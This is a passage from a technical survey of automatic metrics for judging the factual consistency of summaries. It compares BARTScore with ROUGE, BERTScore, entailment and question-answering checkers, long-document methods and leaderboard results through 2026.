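For the government reports, fine-tuning on the same domain more than doubled the correlation, while fine-tuning on arXiv papers left it slightly below that of plain BART. The evidence from the research papers is weaker because, with 204 summaries, a correlation of about 0.3 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the differences in that column could be mostly chance. All four fine-tuned evaluators beat plain BART there, which suggests that part of the benefit may come from learning to summarise long documents of any kind.

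Domain fine-tuning took about four days per dataset on one RTX 3090 graphics card. SummaC, which tests whether the source entails each summary sentence, needed no such training and reached correlations of 0.32 on the research papers and 0.39 on the government reports. The two metrics also tend to catch different errors. SummaC was strong at detecting wrong entities. BARTScore was weak at this, perhaps because BART still gives a fairly high probability to a related name from the same document, but it was better at detecting when a summary connected sentences wrongly. Averaging the normalised scores of SummaC and the fine-tuned BARTScore raised the correlations to 0.38 and 0.59.

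All the summaries in this test came from BART and PEGASUS models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same two datasets. The in-domain evaluator therefore had the same model family and fine-tuning data as half of the systems it scored, and it could moderately favour BART's summaries without the correlations showing it.

### What to do with long sources

BART reads at most 1,024 tokens, so users usually truncate longer sources. This is a minor problem for CNN/DailyMail, where articles average fewer than 800 tokens, but a serious one for arXiv papers and GovReport, which average about 6,400 and 9,400. To estimate the loss, *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* had people trace sentences of the reference summaries back to the source paragraphs they drew on. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 80% of this important content. With limits of roughly 4,000 and 8,000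 tokens, the loss was about 40% and 20%.

A summary sentence based on text cut from the end of the input can still score well if it is predictable from the title and introduction. But the score can't reflect whether the sentence matches the missing text, so a correct but surprising result from the end of a paper may score worse than a wrong but conventional one. Systems that summarise only the opening of a document would have an unfair advantage over systems that use all of it.

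The evaluators in the table above accepted inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The researchers extended BART with Longformer, in which each token attends mainly to its neighbours, and reused BART's position information for the additional positions. The whole summary and most of the source can then fit in one calculation.

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, leave BART as it is and give it only the passages that matter:

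1. The program splits the source and the summary into sentences and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, it finds the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. It joins each of these to the sentence before and the sentence after it, which gives three short passages.
4. It computes the BARTScore of the summary sentence given each passage and keeps the highest.
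5. It averages these highest scores over all the sentences in the summary.

If $s_j$ is the *j*-th of *J* summary sentences and $c_{jk}$ is the *k*-th passage for it, then

$$\text{LongDocFACTScore} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \text{BARTScore}(s_j \mid c_{jk})$$

Bishop and colleagues compared this with ordinary BARTScore on truncated sources, using plain BART-large for both. On their own dataset, LongSciVerify, the Kendall correlation with expert ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for PubMed articles and from 0.49 to 0.61 for arXiv papers. On LongEval, an independent set of rated PubMed summaries, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.29.

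The experts' method may explain part of this difference. For LongSciVerify, they judged each sentence against two passages that a program had selected by embedding similarity, much as the metric does. If the program missed the relevant passage, the experts and the metric could both mark down a correct sentence. The LongEval annotators considered the whole article, so their ratings are a fairer test, but they cover only 40 summaries. On this test, simply counting the two-word sequences shared with the source gave a correlation of 0.26.

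The number of passages used per sentence matters little. Over the two parts of LongSciVerify combined, using one passage gave a correlation of 0.605, using three gave 0.610, and trying every sentence in the source gave 0.575, compared with 0.440 for ordinary BARTScore. Using three passages instead of trying every source sentence mainly saves time. Scoring 15 summaries took 8 seconds instead of 134, while ordinary BARTScore took 1 second. The method brought no real gain on short news articles. Its correlation on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS was 0.65, compared with 0.66 for ordinary BARTScore with the same checkpoint.

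Scoring sentences separately means that BART receives a sentence beginning with "She" without the sentence that names her. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two distant sections may not be fully supported by either passage. The method also removes the context of the whole summary, which probably helped BARTScore detect wrongly connected sentences. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their metric, like other factuality metrics, favours extractive summaries. They didn't try it with a fine-tuned checkpoint, so it is unclear how much it would improve on domain fine-tuning alone.

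### Settings to record

Anyone who reports a BARTScore should state:

- the direction in full, such as "summary given source", because labels like "faithfulness" have changed meaning between papers
- the exact checkpoint and any further fine-tuning data
- any prompts, and whether their tokens count towards the average
- whether the score is a sum or an average per token, and the formula for any rescaling
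- the maximum input length, the share of sources that exceeded it, and whether the program cut them, split them or used an extended model

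## How BARTScore compares with ROUGE and BERTScore

Papers often report BARTScore alongside two older metrics, ROUGE and BERTScore. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference summaries affects scores, surveyed summarisation papers from recent conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. Both metrics normally compare a summary with a reference summary, but either can use the source document instead.

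### ROUGE counts shared words

ROUGE dates from 2004 and counts the n-grams, or sequences of *n* consecutive words, that two texts have in common. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Let $S_n$ be the number of n-grams that the summary *y* shares with the reference *r*, and let $|y|_n$ and $|r|_n$ be the number of n-grams in each. Then

$$P_n = \frac{S_n}{|y|_n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{S_n}{|r|_n}, \qquad F_n = \frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

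Precision, $P_n$, is the share of the summary's n-grams that occur in the reference. Recall, $R_n$, is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the summary. $F_n$ combines the two, and a figure labelled just "ROUGE" is usually this one. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(y, r)}{|y|_1}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(y, r)}{|r|_1}$$

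Suppose the reference is "The mayor resigned on Monday". One system writes "The mayor quit on Monday", which is true, and another writes "The mayor resigned on Friday", which is false. Each sentence shares four of its five words with the reference, in the same order, so both score 0.8 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The false sentence scores higher on ROUGE-2, at 0.75, because it contains three of the reference's four pairs of adjacent words. The true sentence contains only two, "The mayor" and "on Monday", and scores 0.50.

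This preference comes entirely from the position of the changed word. A change in the middle of a sentence breaks two word pairs, while a change at the end breaks one. If all three sentences began with the weekday, as in "On Monday the mayor resigned", the true version with "quit" would score 0.75 and the false version with "Friday" would score 0.50.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, add "not" to the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". The new sentence has the opposite meaning but still gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.93 against the original.

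Different versions of ROUGE also give slightly different scores. BARTScore's code repository includes both a wrapper for the original ROUGE program and a separate Python version, which counts a repeated n-gram only once. If the reference is "caught on camera", the Python version would give "caught on camera camera camera" a perfect ROUGE-1 score, while a version that counts every repeat would give it 0.75.

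### BERTScore compares word vectors

ROUGE counts exact matches, so it treats "quit" and "resigned" as completely different. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares meaning instead. It uses BERT, a transformer encoder that Google pretrained to fill in masked words. BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. BERTScore measures how alike two tokens are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

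The matching is greedy, meaning that each token goes with its most similar token in the other text, even if another token has already matched that one. If $\mathbf{y}_j$ and $\mathbf{r}_i$ are the token vectors of the summary and the reference, scaled to length 1, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

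BERTScore handles paraphrase much better than word-matching metrics such as BLEU and METEOR. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign".

BERTScore may still miss the wrong weekday. "Monday" and "Friday" fit into almost the same sentences, so a model trained to fill in gaps is likely to give them similar vectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that their similarity is 0.93, that of "quit" and "resigned" is 0.85, and that of each unchanged word and its counterpart is 0.98, because its context has changed a little. The true sentence then scores (4 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 5 = 0.954 and the false one 0.970. If the unchanged words score the same in both sentences, BERTScore scores the false sentence higher whenever the two weekdays are more alike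 than the two verbs.

BERTScore has an option to weight tokens by inverse document frequency, but this could make its scores a worse guide to factuality. The weight of a token is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If "Monday" occurs in one reference in 20 and "resigned" in one in 200, their weights are 3.0 and 5.3, so a harmless change of verb counts for more than a false weekday.

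BARTScore can make this mistake too. In the earlier worked example, "Monday" had a probability of 0.5 and "Friday" 0.02, so the wrong day made the sentence 25 times less probable. "Resigned" had a probability of 0.6, so if nothing else changes, the true sentence with "quit" in its place still scores higher as long as BART gives "quit" more than 0.024. But BART computes the probability of "Friday" with the article as input, and fine-tuning has trained it to predict such words correctly, whereas BERT's pretraining doesn't directly train it to keep the vectors of two weekdays apart.

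Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a real paraphrase would score higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685 and ROUGE-L 0.536. BERTScore's use of context clearly helps, but it would still get nearly a third of such comparisons wrong.

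A small unsupported detail in an otherwise faithful text poses a similar problem. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared 120 short hotel advertisements written by a language model with the hotel descriptions they were based on. About 20 people judged each advertisement for invented or contradictory content. BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with their judgments, compared with 0.63 for a simple count of the words shared with the description. With 120 texts, that difference may be due to chance, but BERTScore showed no advantage. The researchers note that embedding similarity stays high whenever two texts are on the same topic, so it hardly reflects small unsupported details.

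A BERTScore also depends on which model computes it and on whether the paper reports precision, recall or *F*. The download page for *bert-score* on PyPI lists RoBERTa-large as the default model and a version of DeBERTa as the recommended one, so many published BERTScores probably don't come from the original BERT. When Zhang and colleagues ranked twelve image-captioning systems, the correlation with human judgments was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for *F* and −0.105 for precision.

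Raw BERTScores tend to fall within a narrow range. The software can rescale them so that the average score of randomly paired sentences becomes 0, which spreads the scores out without changing how the systems rank.

### Agreement with human ratings

Yuan and colleagues compared these metrics with human judgments when they introduced BARTScore. The first four columns of figures below concern factual consistency, and the last concerns how much of the reference's content a summary covers. The BARTScore row is for the checkpoint fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail.

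| Metric | SummEval consistency (Spearman) | Rank19 (accuracy) | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail part (Pearson) | QAGS, XSum part (Pearson) | REALSumm coverage (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.568 | 0.338 | −0.008 | 0.498 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.187 | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.097 | 0.423 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.115 | 0.587 | 0.357 | 0.024 | 0.488 |
| BERTScore | 0.110 | 0.713 | 0.576 | 0.024 | 0.440 |
| Prism | 0.345 | 0.780 | 0.479 | 0.025 | 0.411 |
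| BARTScore | 0.382 | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.475 |

BARTScore leads on all four consistency tests, and by a wide margin on three. On Rank19, which pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, ROUGE-1 scores the correct sentence higher in about 212 of 373 pairs, BERTScore in 266 and BARTScore in 312. On SummEval, the correlations of the other BARTScore checkpoints range from 0.311 to 0.401, so even the weakest has nearly twice the correlation of ROUGE-1.

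The reason BARTScore does better is less clear. Its model was fine-tuned on thousands of CNN/DailyMail summaries, while BERTScore used a model with no training in summarisation. Without that fine-tuning, BARTScore falls slightly behind BERTScore on Rank19 and on the XSum part of QAGS. Prism, which also scores text by its probability but uses a paraphrasing model, does better than BERTScore on SummEval and Rank19 but worse on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. Scoring by probability therefore seems to help, but a good part of BARTScore's lead comes from fine-tuning.

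### Source or reference?

The comparison is fair only if ROUGE and BERTScore also had access to the source. A reference leaves out most of the article, so a metric that uses only the reference will penalise many true statements. Yuan and colleagues don't state which text they used, but it was probably the source for Rank19 and QAGS. They say that matching metrics could in principle measure factuality, as a relation between source and summary, and they point to these results as the test. The source in Rank19 is also only one sentence long, so it is a natural text to compare with.

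The QAGS figures also support this. Wang and colleagues, who created that dataset, tested the same metrics against the reference summaries. On the CNN/DailyMail part, they found correlations of 0.177 for ROUGE-2 and 0.276 for BERTScore, far below the 0.459 and 0.576 in the table. The most likely explanation is a different comparison text, because a different embedding model could explain the change in BERTScore but not in ROUGE, which uses no model.

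For SummEval, the paper doesn't specify whether ROUGE and BERTScore used references. If they did, the wide gap between them and BARTScore is partly due to the metrics having different inputs. BERTScore can do better on this data than 0.110. *QAFactEval* (2021), which compares factual consistency metrics, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.26 for a variant named BertScore-FFCI.

When ROUGE is computed against the source, precision and recall should be reported separately, because *F* depends mostly on the summary's length. Suppose an article has 800 words and a 40-word summary uses only words that occur in it. Ignoring repeated words, the summary's precision is 1, its recall is 0.05 and its *F* is 0.095. A 60-word summary with ten words that the article lacks has a lower precision, 0.83, but its recall is 0.0625 and its *F* rises to 0.116. Precision penalises unsupported words, but it doesn't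 always agree best with human judgments. When Schmidtová and colleagues compared the advertisements with their descriptions, ROUGE-L recall correlated with the human judgments at 0.56, *F* at 0.41 and precision at 0.38.

### Why XSum is so hard

No metric in the 2021 comparison had a correlation above 0.184 with human scores on the XSum part of QAGS. Squaring that gives 0.034, so even BARTScore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those scores.

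The human scores are part of the problem. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary sentence was consistent, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.51 for the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.34 for XSum. An XSum summary is normally a single sentence, so its score is either 0 or 1, with no intermediate values to compare a metric against.

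XSum's references are sentences taken out of the articles. Wang and colleagues put the missing sentence back before showing an article to the workers, because it often contained details, such as first names, found nowhere else in the text. Anyone who runs a metric on the article without that sentence will get low scores for details that the workers could verify.

*QAFactEval* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.20 for BertScore-FFCI on this part of QAGS, while the table gives a Pearson correlation of 0.024 for BERTScore. These are different coefficients, but BERTScore's result clearly depends a good deal on the set-up. Even a correlation of 0.20 is too low to make any of these metrics a good measure of factuality in XSum summaries.

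### Where ROUGE holds up

ROUGE-1 has the highest correlation in the table for content coverage on REALSumm, at 0.498, compared with 0.475 for BARTScore and 0.440 for BERTScore. This makes sense because the human score is the share of the reference's facts that the summary conveys. Summaries that convey the same facts about a news story often use the same names and numbers, which ROUGE counts directly. ROUGE also runs in a fraction of a second without a graphics processor.

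The result depends on how people judged coverage, though. Another dataset in the same paper contains summaries of 60 Newsroom articles from seven systems, and people rated how well each summary captured the article's key ideas. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.130 with these ratings, compared with 0.646 for BARTScore with plain BART. Yuan and colleagues point out that the seven systems differ a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, yet ROUGE-1 still correlated weakly. ROUGE is probably a good measure of coverage when the reference defines what a summary should cover, but a much weaker one when readers decide that from the article.

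### The choice of reference

A different reference can reverse a ROUGE ranking. Suppose the reference for the mayor story had been "On Monday the mayor stepped down", which means the same as the original. The true sentence with "quit" and the false one with "Friday" tied on ROUGE-1 before, but now the true one scores 0.73 and the false one 0.55. The false sentence used to score higher on ROUGE-2, but now it scores 0.22 and the true one 0.44.

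Fabbri and colleagues cite work from 2004 on whether this matters over a whole test set, which concluded that several references bring ROUGE closer to human judgment but that one is enough. *References Matter* tested the effect on three datasets in which several people summarised each text, including SummEval, which has eleven references per article. The researchers picked references at random, ranked the systems by each metric, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per text, however, the rankings from ROUGE had only a very weak to moderate Kendall correlation with each other, so two teams with equally good references could easily have disagreed about which system was better. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings.

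The same study scored each human summary in SummEval against the other human summaries of that article. The best and worst scores for an article differed by an average of about 35 ROUGE-1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The outputs of all the summarisation systems for one article spanned less than 20 points, and those of recent large language models spanned much less. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the sets of references differed slightly, but a gap of a few ROUGE points between two systems on one article means very little.

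Using references also means taking a human summary as the standard to aim for. In one study, three graduate students rated summaries of 48 texts from twelve genres without knowing who had written them. For consistency, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.61 out of 5, while Claude 3.5's and the human ones both averaged 4.48. For coherence, Claude 3.5's averaged 4.75 and the human ones 4.54. When a system writes as well as the people who wrote the references, lower similarity to those references may only mean that it writes differently. The study found little or no correlation between reference-based metrics and human ratings of these newer summaries.

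### Summaries that people preferred and metrics marked down

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) had already found that metric scores did not match readers' preferences. It compared GPT-3, which was given only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences, with BRIO and T0, which had both been trained on standard summarisation datasets. BRIO was a leading fine-tuned summariser, and T0 had been trained on many tasks at once, including summarisation. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three crowd workers chose the best and worst summaries.

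| System | Best, CNN articles | Best, BBC articles | ROUGE-L, CNN test set | ROUGE-L, XSum test set | BERTScore, CNN test set | BERTScore, XSum test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.71 | 20.60 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.44 | 41.04 | 0.864 | 0.901 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.46 | 35.84 | 0.859 | 0.896 |

Readers preferred GPT-3 by more than 20 percentage points, but it scored lowest on both metrics. On the XSum test set, its ROUGE-L was only half of BRIO's. The researchers computed the metrics on older test articles but gave readers only new ones, because GPT-3 might have seen the older ones in training. Readers often disagreed, and all three chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Still, its lead among readers is far too large to dismiss.

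T0's results suggest the cause. T0 had trained on three of the four datasets in the study, CNN, DailyMail and XSum, and it beat GPT-3 on ROUGE on all three. On Newsroom, which T0 had not trained on, GPT-3 scored higher, with a ROUGE-L of 22.18 compared with 21.41. Training on a dataset teaches a system the length, wording and choice of detail of that dataset's references, and summaries that resemble the references get higher ROUGE scores. A metric can therefore favour some systems over others even if it doesn't use a language model.

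Scoring against the source instead of a reference did not solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues ran several factual consistency checkers that work this way, and most gave GPT-3's CNN summaries lower scores than those of PEGASUS, although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read GPT-3's output. On XSum, which uses BBC articles, most gave GPT-3 higher scores. The researchers noticed that scores tended to fall as summaries used more new wording. GPT-3 reworded more than BRIO on CNN articles and less than BRIO on BBC articles, which fits that pattern. Some of the checkers had also been trained on reference summaries as examples of correct text.

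BARTScore was not among the metrics tested, but its CNN/DailyMail checkpoint was trained on the same references. It could plausibly give an accurate GPT-3 summary a lower score because its style differs from theirs, even when it compares the summary only with the source.

### Tests with only one generator

None of this would show up in a validation set whose summaries all come from one system. Of the four consistency tests in the 2021 comparison, only SummEval includes more than one system. The summaries in the XSum part of QAGS all come from one BART model, the 235 in the CNN/DailyMail part come from a single older summariser, and the sentence pairs in Rank19 come from another.

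When all the summaries come from one model, correlation with human ratings cannot show whether a metric favours that model, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose BARTScore gives three BART summaries −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, and people rate them 0, 0.5 and 1. The Pearson correlation is 1. If the metric added an undeserved 0.5 to each summary's score, the scores would be −0.7, −0.5 and −0.3, and the correlation would still be 1.

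Adding three summaries by another system, with the same human ratings and scores of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, lowers the correlation over all six to 0.55. BART's summaries average −0.5 and the other system's average −1.0, although people rated them equally. This bias can't be detected with summaries from only one system.

The accuracy of 0.836 on Rank19 also can't show whether the metric favours models like its own, because any bonus for the generator would go to both the correct and the incorrect sentence in each pair and cancel out.

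### Does BERTScore favour systems built on BERT?

BERTScore raises the same worry about favouritism, since many summarisers use BERT to read the source. The risk seems smaller than for BARTScore, because BERTScore doesn't compute how probable a summary is and so doesn't directly reward text that its own model would have written. It could still favour BERT-based summarisers indirectly, since a summariser that uses BERT's vectors to choose sentences may choose ones that score well on a metric using similar vectors. Researchers can also train a summariser to raise its BERTScore, as in work that Zhang and colleagues mention, and this would give it an advantage on the metric whatever its model family.

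Neither the main experiments in the BERTScore paper nor the comparison by Yuan and colleagues directly tests whether BERTScore favours systems that use BERT. The BERTScore experiments covered translation and image captions. Yuan and colleagues checked how far BARTScore's ranking of the REALSumm systems departs from the human ranking, but didn't do the same for BERTScore. At least six of those systems use BERT, so the same data could be used to test whether BERTScore ranks them higher than human judges do for content coverage.

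## Other ways to score factual consistency

BARTScore measures factual support indirectly, through the probability of the summary's words. Other metrics test for support more directly, some by classifying each statement as supported or unsupported, and others by comparing the answers that a model draws from the source and from the summary. These metrics also contain pretrained models, so they can still overlap with the model that wrote the summary, but the overlap affects their scores differently.

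### Entailment checkers

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models take two texts and classify the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neither. A metric can check a summary by giving an NLI model the source as the first text and a summary sentence as the second.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, introduced a checker of this kind called FactCC. They had no large collection of labelled errors, so they made one with simple rules:

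1. A program picks a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article and labels it correct.
2. It translates the sentence into another language and back, which gives a paraphrase that is also labelled correct.
3. It makes incorrect versions by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not".
4. It duplicates or drops a few words at random, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy text.

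They then fine-tuned BERT-base to read a whole article and one sentence, and to label the sentence "consistent" or "inconsistent". On 503 sentences from real summarisers, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent texts that a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent texts that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and BERT fine-tuned on ordinary NLI data reached 52%.

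*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the poor results of ordinary NLI models to the length of the input. These models are trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles. In one example, an NLI model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, even though the article did not support one of the three sentences.

SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence. In the example, these probabilities are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. The drop is this large because the summary has just three sentences. In a ten-sentence summary, one such sentence would lower the score by only about 0.1.

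A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the entailment probabilities for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It learns to weigh them from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. Across six datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 62.8% for FactCC. Both versions can miss support that is spread over several source sentences.

### Question-answering metrics

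QAGS, which Wang and colleagues introduced along with the dataset of the same name, works in four steps:

1. A model writes questions whose answers are names, dates and other phrases in the summary.
2. A second model answers the questions from the source.
3. The program compares these answers with the answers from the summary.
4. It averages the agreement over all the questions.

If a summary gives the wrong day for the mayor's resignation, the answer to "When did the mayor resign?" is "Friday" in the summary and "Monday" in the source, but the answer to "Who resigned?" is "the mayor" in both. The score depends on which questions the model writes.

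*TRUE* gives an example of a false summary that Q², a related metric, scored highly. The source text said French police had interviewed the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary said the claims were that she "worked illegally". The score was high because most of Q²'s questions had the same answer in both texts.

QuestEval also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary. A summary that leaves out important content then scores lower even if everything in it is true, so QuestEval measures coverage as well as consistency. It was also slow in a speed test by Laban and colleagues, checking about 23 articles a minute while SummaC checked more than 430.

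QAGS uses BART to write its questions and BERT to answer them, and QuestEval uses T5 for both. A QAGS score doesn't include the probability that BART gives to the summary, but BART could still affect the score indirectly, for instance if it wrote better questions about sentences that resemble its own output.

### Checkers trained on mixed or synthetic data

AlignScore uses RoBERTa-large, a model closely related to BERT, trained on data from seven tasks that include NLI, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences, as *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes. AlignScore then scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores.

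AlignScore needed 4.7 million training examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) used far fewer but made them harder, with help from OpenAI's GPT models. One of its two procedures starts with a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim.
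4. GPT-4 writes further documents with one sentence left out, and checks that the fact no longer follows.

For the claim that the mayor resigned on Monday, the two sentences might be "The council voted on Sunday" and "The mayor resigned the next day". A document with only one of them doesn't support the claim. The other procedure starts with real documents, has GPT-4 summarise parts of them and then removes sentences one at a time.

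The researchers used the resulting 14,000 examples to fine-tune three models: RoBERTa-large (starting from AlignScore's weights), DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large. They also trained the last two on 21,000 NLI examples. A claim counts as supported if the model's score is above 0.5.

| Metric | Pretrained model | Main training data |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | BERT-base | News sentences altered by rules |
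| SummaC | ALBERT-XL, a compact variant of BERT | NLI sentence pairs |
| QAGS | BART (questions), BERT (answers) | Questions and answers |
| QuestEval | T5 | Questions and answers |
| AlignScore | RoBERTa-large | Seven tasks |
| MiniCheck | RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-large or Flan-T5-large | Examples made with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

### Why a classifier depends less on its own writing habits

Every choice of words raises or lowers a BARTScore. A classifier takes the same words as input but outputs only the probability of a label. Let *c* be 1 if the source *x* supports the summary *y* and 0 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that had learned its training data perfectly would give the odds

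$$\frac{P(c=1 \mid x,y)}{P(c=0 \mid x,y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x,c=1)}{p(y \mid x,c=0)} \cdot \frac{P(c=1 \mid x)}{P(c=0 \mid x)}$$

Another approach is to divide a wording's probability in supported text by its probability in unsupported text. Suppose, with invented figures, that "quit" has a probability of 0.05 in both. The ratio is 1, so this unusual but accurate word doesn't change the odds of support, whereas BARTScore would penalise it. If "Friday" has a probability of 0.01 in supported text and 0.2 in unsupported text, it divides the odds of support by 20, and BARTScore would penalise it too.

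A style shared by the evaluator and a generator cancels out in the same way if it is equally common under both labels. MiniCheck's training data comes close to this because it pairs the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't. The claim's wording therefore reveals little about the label, even when GPT-4 wrote it. FactCC's data is less balanced because swapping words by rule often produces awkward sentences, such as "It comes after your estranged wife Mona Dotcom filed...". The classifier may therefore learn to treat awkwardness as a sign of error and miss errors in fluent text.

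A classifier's training data can also come from a single generator. *TRUE* includes the metric CTC, whose model was trained to detect unsupported tokens generated by BART. It might catch BART's errors more reliably than other systems' errors, which would put BART at a disadvantage.

### Rankings up to 2024

*TRUE* (2022), the pooled benchmark that includes BARTScore, rates each metric by the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability, given here as a percentage, that the metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50. The benchmark averages the results over nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases.

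| Metric | Average | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail part | QAGS, XSum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B fine-tuned on NLI data | 81.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 83.5 | 70.9 |
| BARTScore | 72.2 | 80.9 | 53.8 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 69.1 | 49.5 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 64.2 | 56.3 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 76.4 | 64.9 |

BARTScore matched SummaC on the CNN/DailyMail summaries but was close to guessing on XSum. The NLI models did well on the same summaries, so noisy human labels can't be the main reason BARTScore did poorly there. The researchers put BARTScore at some disadvantage by using the paraphrase-trained checkpoint instead of the CNN/DailyMail one, which does better on QAGS. The leading NLI model was also very large, but a much smaller T5 trained the same way still averaged 76.8.

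Averaging the scores of the top three metrics raised the result to 86.0, so these metrics often make different mistakes. The researchers also read 80 texts that all three appeared to misjudge and found that people had mislabelled 35 of them.

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) asked whether such results hold for newer summarisers, though they did not evaluate BARTScore. Their benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine datasets and groups the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from systems that predate the transformer, which make more obvious errors.

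QAFactEval, another question-answering metric, had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% on these older summaries but 61.6% on those from BART, PEGASUS and T5. SummaC-Conv fell from 78.9% to 70.3%. Early ChatGPT judges did no better overall, and no metric was best for both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. A high average on a pooled benchmark could therefore be a poor guide to how well a metric judges BART's summaries.

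### Standings in 2025 and 2026

MiniCheck introduced LLM-AggreFact in 2024, and it has become the main public leaderboard for this task. It combines the newer summaries from AggreFact with text from large language models, and scores checkers by their average balanced accuracy across datasets. The averages below cover the original ten datasets and leave out RAGTruth, which was added later, so that the years are comparable.

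| Checker | Year | Average of ten datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 2024 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 2024 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 2024 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 2025 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Frontier model as judge (sample) | 2026 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
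| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

The judges are large language models that are given the document and the claim and assess whether the document supports the claim. The figures for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, come from *HalluGuard* (2025). The 2026 figures come from *GauntletScore*, in which Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system their company sells. The system splits each claim into parts, asks up to three models about them and combines the answers by a fixed rule.

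By mid-November 2026, "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text, held the top five places on the leaderboard. They averaged between 78.5% and 79.5% over all eleven datasets, and GauntletScore also reached 79.5%. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so these scores are too close to rank the systems reliably. The frontier model, which Hobbs and Hinson do not name, did about as well as GauntletScore on a sample of 2,992 claims. A single LLM judge can therefore match the best specialised systems, although it may have a self-bias.

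Progress is less clear on news summaries than in the average scores. MiniCheck scored 69.9% on CNN/DailyMail in 2024, higher than the 2026 results of the six published systems with the best averages, which range from 63.9% to 67.8%. This part of the test has only 57 unsupported summaries, so catching one more raises a system's score by almost a full percentage point.

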